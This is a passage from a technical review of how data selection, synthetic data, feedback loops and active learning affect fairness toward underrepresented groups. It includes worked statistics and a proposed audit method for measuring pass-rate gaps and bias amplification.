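Generated examples help an underrepresented group only if they resemble the group's real examples in ways that matter for the task. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, analysed the use of synthetic data to share private records, improve models and make statistical estimates more precise. They concluded that synthetic data is a poor fit for the problem in many existing and proposed uses. One reason is that, in general, nobody knows which properties of the real data a generator has reproduced. They give this reason for shared records, but it seems to apply to training data as well.

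They note that developers often check synthetic records by comparing every pair of attributes with the real data. In an invented example where this check fails, half of the patients are men and half are women, and half of each have a certain disease. Among the men, all of the sick and none of the healthy have chest pain, and the reverse is true among the women. Over all patients, no two of sex, chest pain and the disease are related. A generator could therefore match every pair by making all three attributes independent, but a model trained on its output would not learn how chest pain relates to the disease in either sex.

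FAC Synthesis carries a further risk because it favours extreme examples at several steps. It describes a feature from the ten fragments that activate it most, guides the generator with a strong example of the feature, and keeps the outputs with the highest activation. If the feature responds to a dialect, an unmistakably dialectal phrase may activate it more than one that mixes the dialect with standard English, as many speakers do. The generated data could then caricature the dialect while still scoring well on coverage.

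One of Li and colleagues' examples shows how artificial such text can be. A feature related to flattery responds to the words "Sure, I'd". To activate it, the generator wrote a message in which an art history professor hopes that the chatbot will agree, "perhaps acting like you are saying Sure, I'd be happy to agree". The message contains the right words, but it is hard to imagine a person writing it. This single example concerns a phrase and isn't evidence about minorities. But web text already has a similar problem with dialect. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged that half of the supposed African American Language they checked probably wasn't written by native speakers.

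Image generators could misrepresent groups if their variants drift towards the kinds of people they usually produce. DALL·E 3, for instance, showed disproportionately white, young and female people by default. If a generator made five variants of a photograph of an old man and some showed a younger man, the dataset would gain fewer than five images of old men. BRIDGE didn't measure how faithful its variants were to the originals. A developer could check this for images of people by showing reviewers the original and its variants in random order and asking them to judge the person's age, skin tone and gender in each.

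Filtering the output may not solve the problem. Rezaei and colleagues describe several methods that use CLIP to keep only generated images that match their labels. If CLIP gives a lower score to an accurate picture of a woman sheriff, such a filter could remove pictures the developer generated to correct a skew.

Real examples may be a better remedy where they exist. Rezaei and colleagues also cite studies in which retrieving more real images from a generator's training data worked better than using the generator's output. A group that is rare in one pool may be well represented in another, or its members may be willing to contribute examples. Unlike retrieval, collecting examples from members does not require an encoder that recognises the group.

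## Repeated rounds of selection and training

An encoder may select the training data for a model that later selects data itself. If the first encoder drops too many pictures of some group, the next model trains on fewer of them and may give that group even lower scores. Whether the skew grows, levels off or shrinks depends mainly on where each round's candidates come from and how much the people in a model's training data affect its scores.

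Hardly any of the evidence on repeated rounds comes from selecting data by embeddings. Most experiments add a model's own labels or generated examples to its training data. In others, a model selects which examples people label next, usually those where its predictions are least certain.

### The chain from OpenAI's CLIP

The best-known chain of selection and training is well documented. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select the data for LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B, and other developers then trained open versions of CLIP on those datasets.

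The next round would use a LAION-trained model to select a later dataset, but the best-known later filters weren't trained on LAION. DataComp's developers filtered CommonPool with OpenAI's CLIP, as LAION's developers had done with their own data. Data Filtering Networks, which researchers at Apple and the University of Washington introduced in 2023, are CLIP-style models trained to filter data. The main version learned from a separate collection of higher-quality captioned images. The high bias that Ghate and colleagues found in models trained on data selected by such networks is therefore not evidence that bias accumulates over repeated rounds.

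No one appears to have measured a group's share of the data, or a model's bias, at each link of this chain.

### What three rounds could do

Take again a group that makes up 20% of the pool and passes at two thirds of the majority's rate. If each round selects from the previous round's output and the ratio stays fixed, the group's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) shrink by the same factor each time:

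odds after t rounds = odds in the pool × (2/3)^t

The odds start at 0.25 and fall to 0.167, 0.111 and 0.074, which are shares of 14.3%, 10.0% and 6.9%.

Developers more often return to a fresh pool. With a fixed ratio, the group's share is then 14.3% after every round. It falls further only if the new encoder treats the group worse than the old one did. In an invented example, each encoder passes on part of the skew in its training data, so that

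ratio of pass rates = 2/3 × √(group's odds in the last selected data / its odds in the pool)

The ratio is 2/3 in the first round, 0.544 in the second and 0.492 in the third, and it settles at 4/9.

| Group's share | Selecting from the last output | Fresh pool, fixed ratio | Fresh pool, part of the skew passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Round 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Round 2 | 10.0% | 14.3% | 12.0% |
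| Round 3 | 6.9% | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| In the long run | 0% | 14.3% | 10.0% |

Without the square root, each encoder would pass on the whole skew, and the share would fall to 14.3%, 10.0% and 6.9% even with a fresh pool. A fresh pool therefore protects a group only if the encoder's scores depend weakly enough on the group's share of its training data. Nobody seems to have measured that dependence for CLIP.

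Selecting each round's data from the previous round's output also shrinks the dataset quickly. With pass rates of 30% and 20%, three rounds would reduce CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs to about 300 million. Developers still sometimes apply several filters in sequence, as with the LAION-Aesthetics datasets. But these filters can have opposite effects. The CLIP filter lowered women's share of the faces in CommonPool, while the stricter aesthetic threshold favoured captions that mention women.

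### When feedback stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when a skew stops growing in a related loop, where a model's labels are used to train the next model. In their example, people post photographs with tags from an image-tagging model, and the developer later collects the tagged photographs to retrain it. The first model learns only from human labels. Each round then adds m examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model, and the developer trains a new model on everything collected so far.

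How the model picks its labels affects whether a bias grows from one round to the next. Suppose a dataset has pictures of women in hospitals that give no clue whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of them have the label "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label them all "nurse", which makes the next dataset more skewed. A model that labels a random two thirds of them "nurse" leaves the proportion unchanged.

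Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of a model's labels stays, on average, within some δ of the bias in its training data. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, then however many rounds there are,

extra bias compared with the human labels ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

In the worst case, once the dataset's extra bias has settled at some value b, the model's labels have an extra bias of b + δ. Only k of every m + k new examples have those labels, so b = (b + δ) × k / (m + k), which gives b = δ × k / m. Adding δ gives the bound on the model's extra bias, δ × (1 + k / m). If δ is 2 percentage points, that extra bias can't exceed 4 points when half the new labels come from the model, or 10 points when 80% do, but there is no limit when all of them do.

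The invented example above works the same way. If a fraction f of the skew carries over from each round to the next, the total effect is 1 / (1 − f) times that of a single round. In the labeling loop, f is the fraction of new labels that the model produces.

The first experiment used small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.3 percentage points when half the new labels came from the model, and by 0.8 points when 80% did. Accuracy improved at the same time because the dataset was growing.

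Gender predictions were much less stable. The imSitu dataset has pictures of activities such as cooking, with labels for who is doing them. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the labels were female, about 70% on average. Before any feedback, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this had risen to 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels, and to 97% when it supplied 80%. Ordinary training had added about 20 points and feedback only another five to seven, although feedback could have added at most 10. With a δ of 20 points, the bound was above 100%, so it had no practical use.

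For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions became more male, so the two changes would partly cancel out in an overall count.

In a third experiment, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences, and its completions made up 80% of each round's new data. When it drew each word at random from the more likely candidates, the average number of quotation marks in its completions, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it used beam search, which looks for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the bound. The paper suggests this is because a language model using beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

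The theory doesn't apply directly to a CLIP filter, because it assumes that only the labels change while the pictures always come from the same distribution, and a filter changes which pictures remain. But using a fixed threshold resembles always choosing the most likely label, since it keeps every example just above the threshold and none just below it. Keeping examples at random, with a probability that rises with their score, might therefore make repeated filtering more stable, though this is a guess that would need testing.

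### Training on a predecessor's labels and pictures

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied longer chains of models, most of them without new real data. In one set of experiments, each classifier was trained on generated images labelled by the previous classifier. On two digit datasets that they had coloured to create a majority and a minority group, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On one of these datasets, both of their measures of unfairness rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On FairFace, accuracy fell from 57% to chance level within ten generations.

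In other experiments, each generator also learned from its predecessor's pictures. On Celeb-A, the minority gender disappeared from the generated pictures. The effect on groups was hard to predict, however. Pictures generated from one set of digits increasingly resembled an 8, with little change in the balance of colours. FairFace pictures deteriorated badly but kept their balance of groups.

Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the deterioration considerably. That agrees with the bound, in which new human labels limit the bias.

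Wyllie and colleagues also tested whether selection could reduce unfairness in the loop. Their method draws more examples than it needs, uses classifiers to predict each one's group and label, and selects an equal number from every combination. For a batch of 100 with two groups and two labels, it might draw 125 examples and select up to 25 from each combination. If a combination has too few examples, the method fills the remaining places at random. When only the labels came from earlier models, this reduced unfairness on both digit datasets and on Celeb-A. It didn't help on FairFace, because the first generator produced so few faces of the six non-white races that the method found none.

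The method selects examples by predicted group and label, not by embeddings or uncertainty. Any selection method would probably fail on FairFace in the same way, since none can select examples that the pool doesn't contain.

They also found that a developer could easily overlook the damage. In the first set of experiments, a classifier appeared to have nearly 100% accuracy and almost perfect fairness when it was evaluated against its predecessor's labels. The decline was visible only when it was evaluated against the original data.

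### A language model trained on its own biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a similar loop with text. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. The model then wrote the biographies for its next round of training. It either completed human-written openings, which made up about half of each text, or wrote new biographies from three examples. Each later round either continued training the same model or restarted from an earlier one.

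After each round, they asked the model to choose a person's profession from two options and compared its accuracy for men and women. The table gives the typical gap across professions in percentage points (the square root of the average squared gap):

| Extra rounds | Human text only | Completions, same model | Completions, restarted | New texts, same model | New texts, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
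| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

Every version with generated text had a wider gap than the human-text version in every round where the two can be compared, which rules out repeated training as the cause. In the version with completions and the same model, accuracy on male nurses went from 9 points below accuracy on female nurses to 43 points below.

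When the same model kept training on new texts, the gap stopped growing and returned almost to its starting point. But the model's accuracy at choosing professions also fell from 80.1% to 71.7%, and its score on a four-option general knowledge test fell to 24.6%, about the level of guessing. The gap may therefore have narrowed because the model chose the wrong profession for more people in both groups.

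Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the knowledge score barely moved. The later rounds are less clear, because the knowledge score also fell substantially with human text alone. The researchers also note that the model became better at predicting its training text, but they measured this on each round's own text, which may have become easier to predict. Gaps for single professions fluctuated widely, so distinguishing a trend from noise would require repeated runs.

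### Letting the model choose what to label

In active learning, a developer has many unlabelled examples but can afford to have people label only some of them. The developer uses the current model to choose a batch, has people label it, retrains the model, and repeats the process. The chosen examples are usually those for which the model's predictions are uncertain. This might help a neglected group, since predictions tend to be uncertain for kinds of examples that were rare in the training data.

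Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, tested this with BALD, a method that tries to separate uncertainty that more data could resolve from uncertainty that it couldn't. It runs the network many times with random parts switched off and computes

score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

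Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split between two answers. If every run gives 50:50 for one picture, the score is 1 − 1 = 0, because the runs all make the same uncertain prediction. If half the runs give 99% to one answer for a second picture and half give 99% to the other, the average is still 50:50, but each run's entropy is only 0.08 bits and the score is 0.92. BALD therefore selects the second picture for labeling rather than the first.

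They used artificial pictures of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue, with colour as the group. In one dataset, most examples of each letter had the same colour, which created a spurious correlation. In another, one colour was simply rare. A network pretrained on ImageNet requested 50 labels at a time. These are the averages of three runs after people had labelled 10% of the data:

| How examples were chosen | Accuracy gap, colour tied to letter | Accuracy | Accuracy gap, one colour rare | Accuracy |
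|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7 | 87.2% | 4.7 | 88.5% |
| At random, equal numbers of each colour | 10.3 | 86.9% | 2.4 | 90.7% |
| By BALD | 3.6 | 91.7% | 2.1 | 94.1% |

BALD narrowed the gap without using colour labels and also improved accuracy. Balancing the colours hardly helped when colour was tied to the letter, probably because a set with equal numbers of red and blue letters can still have mostly red "a"s and blue "d"s. BALD may have done better because it selected the exceptions to this pattern, as learning scores for coresets often did when researchers kept the hardest examples. Adding a training method that discourages the network from using colour reduced the gaps further, to 2.2 and 0.7 points, but this method requires a colour label for every example.

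The conditions were close to ideal for active learning. The labels were correct, and the pictures contained everything needed to tell the letters apart, so more labels could resolve the model's uncertainty.

An earlier experiment by Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, had a less encouraging result. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. A simple model started with 400 random records and then requested 1,500 more, always choosing those it was least certain about. For each racial group they computed

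uncertainty bias = 1 − (share of confident predictions in the group / share among everyone else)

If 40% of the predictions for one group are confident and 60% of those for everyone else are, the uncertainty bias is 0.33.

Across 150 different starting sets, groups that started with a higher uncertainty bias also tended to end with a higher one. Phillips and colleagues concluded that a skewed starting set has lasting effects and that researchers should correct it before they begin. But within each racial group, the starting value explained only 12% to 26% of the variation in the final value. The groups also ranked in much the same order in every run, with Black people subject to the most uncertainty. This suggests that the disparity came mostly from the records or the model rather than from chance differences between starting sets.

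A shortage of examples probably wasn't the cause, since Black people were the largest group, with 3,175 records compared with 2,103 for white people. Perhaps the few facts in the records, such as age and earlier convictions, predicted rearrest less clearly for them. More labels wouldn't resolve that kind of uncertainty, and the method, unlike BALD, doesn't try to distinguish it from uncertainty that more labels would resolve. The experiment also measured confidence rather than accuracy and didn't compare active learning with random selection, so it can't show which works better.

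### When the labels are biased

More data can make things worse if the labels favour one group. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) compared five ways of choosing what to label: at random, by uncertainty, and by three methods designed to reduce gaps between groups.

Li and colleagues' first test used US census records, which show whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, but only about a tenth of the women. The researchers supposed that a developer was using income as a stand-in for something else, such as what people's skills deserve. To simulate this, they created a second set of labels by changing enough women from "no" to "yes" to match the men's rate. They trained the models on the income labels and evaluated them on both sets.

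The experiments began with ten labelled people and added one at a time up to a budget of 200. With a method designed for fairness, the accuracy gap between women and men on the income labels shrank as more labels were added, and the model seemed to work better for women. On the simulated labels, the model worked worse for women, and the gap grew.

The second test used 1,471 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not. For each tweet, Li and colleagues took the label of the available worker whose errors differed most between tweets in African American English (another name for African American Language) and other tweets. They compared these labels with better ones from an earlier project, whose workers were told to consider context. When they selected data by uncertainty, the measured gap again approached zero while the gap on the better labels widened.

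Both tests were built to have strong bias. The census labels were simulated and the tweet labels were a deliberate worst case, so the tests show that such a reversal can happen, but not how often. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for all five methods, including random selection, so the main problem was the labels rather than the use of uncertainty. But methods that look for the worse-off group and request more of its examples have an additional weakness, because biased labels can make them pick the wrong group.

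Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Without Harm*, propose a method that would share this weakness, although it needs group labels only for a small validation set. Like LESS, it compares gradients, here to estimate how a new example would affect accuracy and the gap between groups. Examples predicted to worsen either are discarded, and those likely to narrow the gap most are then sent for labeling. Both estimates rely on the labels in the validation set, so a developer would need to check those labels especially carefully, which is at least practical for a small set.

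## How fairness evaluation would have to change

Biased labels can hide a widening gap between groups, but developers' usual tests could miss the effects of data selection even if every label were correct.

Developers mostly judge a selection method by average accuracy. If accuracy falls by ten points on a group that makes up 5% of a test set, the average falls by only half a point, and a one-point gain on the rest of the test set more than offsets that loss. Something similar happened when Dharmasiri and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest examples in Waterbirds.

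Evaluators also usually run fairness tests on a finished model with nothing to compare it to. If a generator draws 90% of its chief executives as men, that figure alone can't show whether the data pool, the filter or the training is responsible.

Another problem is that some diversity measures use the same encoder that selected the data. Suppose an encoder places all pictures of women in headscarves close together, and deduplication removes most of them. Removing them raises the average distance between the remaining embeddings, which improves a diversity score based on that distance.

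An audit that could detect these losses would begin by counting examples, which is cheap, and only then train models.

### Counting who passes

The first step is to calculate the pass rate of every group and every combination of groups. Hong and colleagues found that captions with Asian or Latin American identity terms passed the CLIP filter more often when they also mentioned women than when they mentioned men, while the reverse was true for "European". Looking only at gender or only at ethnicity would hide this pattern. But the study included any combination with at least ten captions, and in a group of ten, one caption changes the pass rate by ten percentage points.

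Most web datasets go through several filters, so an auditor also needs to know which one removed a group. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of how a public employment agency matches people with jobs, has a method that would carry over. The auditors divided the process into seven stages and calculated a ratio for each transition:

disparate impact ratio = selection rate of the protected group / selection rate of the reference group

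These ratios multiply across stages. If a group passes a filter for sexual images at 0.95 times the reference rate, deduplication at 0.95 times and a similarity filter at 0.90 times, it passes all three at 0.81 times the reference rate, although no single stage looks alarming.

The auditors also calculated the ratio within subgroups of similar candidates to see whether a disparity remained after accounting for another factor. For image data, the obvious factors are the caption's language and the type of website. If pictures of men and women pass equally often within stock photo sites and within blogs, any overall gap must come from differences in where the pictures were published.

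A gap in pass rates can also be due to chance. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the pass rate of both groups combined. In Hong and colleagues' sample, 847 of 3,070 images labelled male passed (27.6%), as did 608 of 2,444 labelled female (24.9%). The gap is 2.7 percentage points and p is 0.264, so the standard error is 1.19 points and z is about 2.3. If the filter passed both groups at the same rate, a gap at least this wide would occur about 2.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 5.0 points, so the true gap could be trivial or almost twice the measured one.

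The same gap would be undetectable in a group of 100. If 25 of 100 images passed, compared with 27.6% of the 3,070, z would be about 0.6, and chance would produce a gap that wide more than half the time. The shortfall would be significant at the usual 5% level only if 18 or fewer of the 100 passed. An auditor would need about 4,100 images from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.7 points.

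Testing combinations of attributes leaves fewer faces in each group. Two genders, four racial groups and five age ranges make 40 groups, so Hong and colleagues' 5,514 faces would average 138 per group. If an auditor ran 40 tests at the 5% level on an unbiased filter, about two would be significant by chance, so each test needs a stricter cutoff. CommonPool has enough images for larger samples. Hong and colleagues found exactly one face in about 11% of images, so collecting 4,100 pictures of a group that makes up 1% of those faces would mean scanning about 3.7 million images.

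Small samples also make a verdict more sensitive to how the model is run. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested whether numerical settings, such as the precision of the model's arithmetic, could change a fairness audit's outcome. Groups needed at least 100 test records to be included, and error rates also required at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases per group. The settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the threshold, and none of the other 43.

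The next step is to compare associations between groups and labels, such as the share of "doctor" captions that go with pictures of men, before and after selection. To avoid mistaking chance variation for a shift, an auditor should choose the labels in advance, or find suspicious ones in half of the data and test them on the other half.

### Training models for comparison

To find out whether data selection makes a model more biased, an auditor needs to compare models trained on the selected data, on random subsets of equal size and on the whole pool. Suppose the accuracy gap between two groups is 12 points with the selected data, 10 with the random subsets and 9 with the whole pool. Selection then added 2 points to the gap, and having less data added 1. An auditor who compared the selected data only with the whole pool would attribute all 3 points to selection.

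Hall and colleagues found that bias amplification varies with the size of the training set. They trained the same network on between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100, with more passes over the smaller sets so that every model had the same number of updates. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but bias amplification was highest at intermediate sizes. They suspect that a model trained on very little data learns accidental patterns instead of the real bias, so it can't amplify that bias.

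Amplification also depends on the network and how it is trained. It was higher in networks with very little or very much capacity than in those between. Small networks probably rely on whatever is easiest to recognise, which here was the group, while large ones can use the group as extra evidence to make their predictions more confident. When groups were easy to recognise, amplification was strongest early in training. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, gave the best accuracy at a strength of 0.00019 but the least amplification at 0.00052. An audit should therefore use the same network, settings and number of updates for every dataset. Even then, its result might not hold for a much larger model.

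Each comparison also needs several training runs with different random seeds, and a newly drawn random subset for each run. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, trained three types of network five times each on photographs of celebrities. The networks ranked consistently by accuracy, but the confidence intervals for two measures of fairness overlapped, so it was unclear which network was fairer. They also found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers reported a fairness measure without error bars.

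Suppose that the accuracy gap in the example above varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per dataset, the difference between two models' gaps has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. With ten runs per dataset, the standard error of the average difference falls to 0.67 points, so a difference of 2 points is about three standard errors.

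Finally, the auditor compares the models' results for each group on tests that don't depend on the encoder, such as photographs that people have labelled. Tests that use an encoder can give inconsistent scores depending on which one is chosen. According to *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025), this can happen with LIC, a measure of bias amplification in image captions that uses a sentence encoder.

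### Changing only the encoder

These steps measure the effect of selection, but not how much of it comes from the encoder. To isolate the encoder's effect, an auditor repeats the selection with another encoder and keeps the pool, the other filters, the training and the number of selected examples the same. Selecting the same number of examples usually requires a different threshold, because encoders differ in the range of their scores.

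A different encoder may differ in many ways, including how well it recognises a correct caption. A debiased version of the same encoder makes for a cleaner comparison. If a direction g of length 1 corresponds to gender, the auditor can remove it from every embedding x:

x′ = x − (x · g) g

In the earlier example of two sheriffs, the man's picture scored 0.250, the woman's scored 0.240, and the threshold was 0.243. With the gender direction removed, both would score about 0.245. If the threshold stayed near 0.243, both would pass, so the auditor could attribute the woman's exclusion to that direction.

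If an auditor removed part of the embedding and a pass-rate gap fell from 5 points to 2, the removed part would account for 3 points. The other 2 might come from captions or websites, or from gender information left elsewhere in the embedding. Erasing part of an embedding sometimes has little effect, as Han and colleagues found when they tried it with language.

### Which steps researchers have taken

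Several of the studies described so far took some of these steps:

| Study | Groups counted before and after selection | Trained models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, CLIP filter | Yes, including combinations | None |
| OpenAI, DALL·E 2 filter | Only "man" and "woman" in captions | Full and filtered data |
| Slyman and colleagues, SemDeDup | Yes, on a separate labelled dataset | Full data and two selected halves |
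| Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, CLIP filter | No | A random English sample and two filtered sets of the same size |
| Dharmasiri and colleagues, coresets | Yes, mostly for backgrounds and objects | Random and selected subsets of the same size |

None of the web-data studies in the table uses both group counts and a random subset. The missing steps needn't take much work. Filtering the small version of CommonPool leaves 3.84 million pairs, and Hong and colleagues have already published code for counting groups in it. Researchers could train small models on those pairs and on random samples of the same size.

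Some studies have also changed the encoder. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared CLIP with a filter of their own, and Fazla and Hashemi compared CLIP with a ResNet in one selection method. But neither study compared an encoder with a debiased version of itself, so the encoders differed in more than the biases they had learned.

### Measuring what training adds

If a model turns out more skewed than the pool, an auditor may want to know how much of the increase happened in training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first widely used measure. For an activity or object o and a group g, they define a bias score

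b(o, g) = c(o, g) / (sum of c(o, g′) over all groups g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of times that o and g occur together. They calculate the score in the training data and in the model's predictions, and average the increase:

amplification = (1 / number of activities) × sum of [b in predictions − b in training data]

The sum covers the pairs in which the group has more than an equal share, or more than half when there are two groups. In imSitu, women were the cooks in 66% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions, an increase of 0.18. The average increase was 0.05 across all activities and 0.072 across those in which one gender already had a share above 70%.

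Wang and Russakovsky found several flaws in this measure. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, men are about 71% of all the people but only 56% of those pictured with ovens, so ovens are linked to women. The measure instead treats ovens as linked to men, because men make up more than half of the people pictured with them. When the model exaggerated the link to women, lowering men's share by 10 points, the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

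The measure also mixes errors in predicting objects with errors in predicting gender. Men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions, which could mean that the model predicted keyboards too often in pictures of men or predicted men too often in pictures of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men and men too often in pictures of keyboards, so the rise came from errors in predicting gender. When they adjusted the cutoff so that the model predicted men as often as they appeared, the average amplification over all objects fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

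Their own measure keeps the two directions apart. For each group and label, they compute one of these differences:

group to label: Δ = P(predicted label | group) − P(true label | group)

label to group: Δ = P(predicted group | label) − P(true group | label)

They then average Δ over all pairs, keeping its sign if the group and label occur together more often than chance would predict and reversing it otherwise.

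Suppose 30 of the 40 women in a dataset are painting, and 10 of the 40 men are. A model labels all the men correctly but predicts that 36 women are painting. For women, Δ is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and for men it is 0, so the amplification is 0.075. If the model instead predicts that only 24 women are painting, the amplification is −0.075. Comparing accuracy would not show this difference, since the model mislabels at least six women in both cases.

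Both measures compare a model with its own training data, so they do not detect bias that selection added. Suppose men are 60% of the doctors in the pool, 66% in the selected data and 66% in the model's output. Training-stage amplification is zero, and a developer who measured nothing else would miss the six percentage points that the filter added. To measure training-stage amplification, the true labels should come from a held-out part of the selected data, because a test set from the pool would mix the filter's effect with that of training.

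Balancing the selected data makes amplification harder to measure. *DPA* (2024) points out that no earlier measure could give both the direction and the sign of amplification in a balanced dataset. If half the women and half the men in a dataset are painting, neither group is linked with the label. If a model then predicts painting for 60% of the women and 40% of the men, the two differences cancel in Wang and Russakovsky's formula, which gives zero. An auditor of balanced data should therefore look at each group's figures as well as the average.

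Nor does balancing guarantee that training adds no bias of another kind. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare the gap in test error of one model trained on both groups with the gap between two models that each learn from a single group:

amplification = gap with one joint model / gap with separate models

If separate models for two groups have errors of 0.10 and 0.12, and a joint model has errors of 0.10 and 0.14, the gap between the groups grows from 0.02 to 0.04, a ratio of 2. In an analysis of simple linear models, this ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no spurious correlation. Stopping training earlier or penalising large weights can sometimes lower it. An audit that found equal pass rates across groups would still have to test the trained model.

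All of these results depend on the chosen reference. Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly a language model linked occupations to "he" or "she". For the same predictions, bias amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal split, 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics. A pool of web data is the right reference for measuring what a filter did, but it isn't necessarily a fair target.

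### When captions and prompts differ

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much apparent amplification can come from comparing unlike texts. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of people in 62 occupations, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training pictures from LAION whose captions mention the same occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then

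amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

With 25% women in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points.

But the prompts never state a gender, while about 60% of the captions do, especially when the person's gender is unusual for the job. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Restricting the comparison to captions more like the prompts lowered the average:

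| Training captions used in the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in meaning to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 |

When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the amplification because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

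Some amplification remained with two of the four ordinary prompts, and the wording made a large difference. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced 9.4% women, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced 65.1%. People write short prompts, so the 12.57 points reflect something users would notice, but they are poor evidence that training exaggerated what was in the data.

An audit of selection can avoid much of this problem by giving the same prompts to a model trained on selected data and one trained on random data. Any mismatch between prompts and captions then affects both models, though not equally if the filter changes how often captions mention gender. *DebFilter* found that CLIP often gave altered pictures of women a higher score when the prompt stated their gender. Suppose a pool has 60 men captioned "a sheriff", 30 women with the same caption and 30 women captioned "a female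 sheriff". If a filter keeps 20 of the men, 5 of the women captioned "a sheriff" and 15 of those captioned "a female sheriff", it keeps a third of the men and a third of the women. But women's share of the neutral captions falls from 33% to 20%, and a model trained on the selected data would probably generate more men when asked for a sheriff. Counting neutral captions separately would reveal this drop before training.

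### Who belongs to which group

Every step so far requires knowing which people are in which group, and web data rarely include that information. If a tool mislabels 10% of each of two equally large groups at random, a true gap of 5 percentage points in pass rates will appear as 4. Random errors therefore tend to make a disparity look smaller than it is.

If errors in gender labels are related to the filter's score, they can reverse the measured gap in pass rates. Suppose CLIP supplies both the labels and the scores for a pool of 100 men and 100 women. It labels all the men correctly, and 30 of them pass. It labels 80 of the women correctly, of whom 24 pass, and mislabels the other 20 as men, of whom 2 pass. The actual pass rates are 26% for women and 30% for men, but an audit using these labels would show 30% for women (24 of 80) and 26.7% for men (32 of 120).

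Comparing labels from two different tools offers some protection against bias in either tool. Hong and colleagues added CLIP-based labels because commercial face-analysis tools have their own biases, and both kinds of label showed a similar gender gap. Seshadri and colleagues also labelled gender with CLIP, although Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder. They discarded uncertain cases and checked the labels against human judgements, but the pictures most likely to have been discarded are of people CLIP doesn't clearly match to either gender.

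Wang and Russakovsky advise against predicting sensitive attributes where it can be avoided, and prefer labels that people give themselves. Volunteers could supply captioned photographs and describe themselves, and an auditor could run these examples through the filter directly. A few thousand examples wouldn't represent the web, but they would show how often a labelling tool is wrong for each group, so the auditor could correct the tool's counts on larger datasets. For language, members of a community can check a sample of the labels, as native speakers did when they rejected most of the texts a dialect detector had flagged.

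An audit is much easier with complete group labels than it would be on web data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) trained models on US survey records with group labels hidden, but kept all the labels for evaluation. It could therefore measure how missing labels changed which method an audit recommended, but not the extra uncertainty from having to guess who is in each group.

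A file that labels strangers' photographs with guesses about their race or sexuality could harm those people if it leaked, and the guesses might be wrong. Auditors can reduce the risk of a leak by publishing only totals and deleting the individual labels, but then others can't check their work.

### Testing combinations with fewer queries

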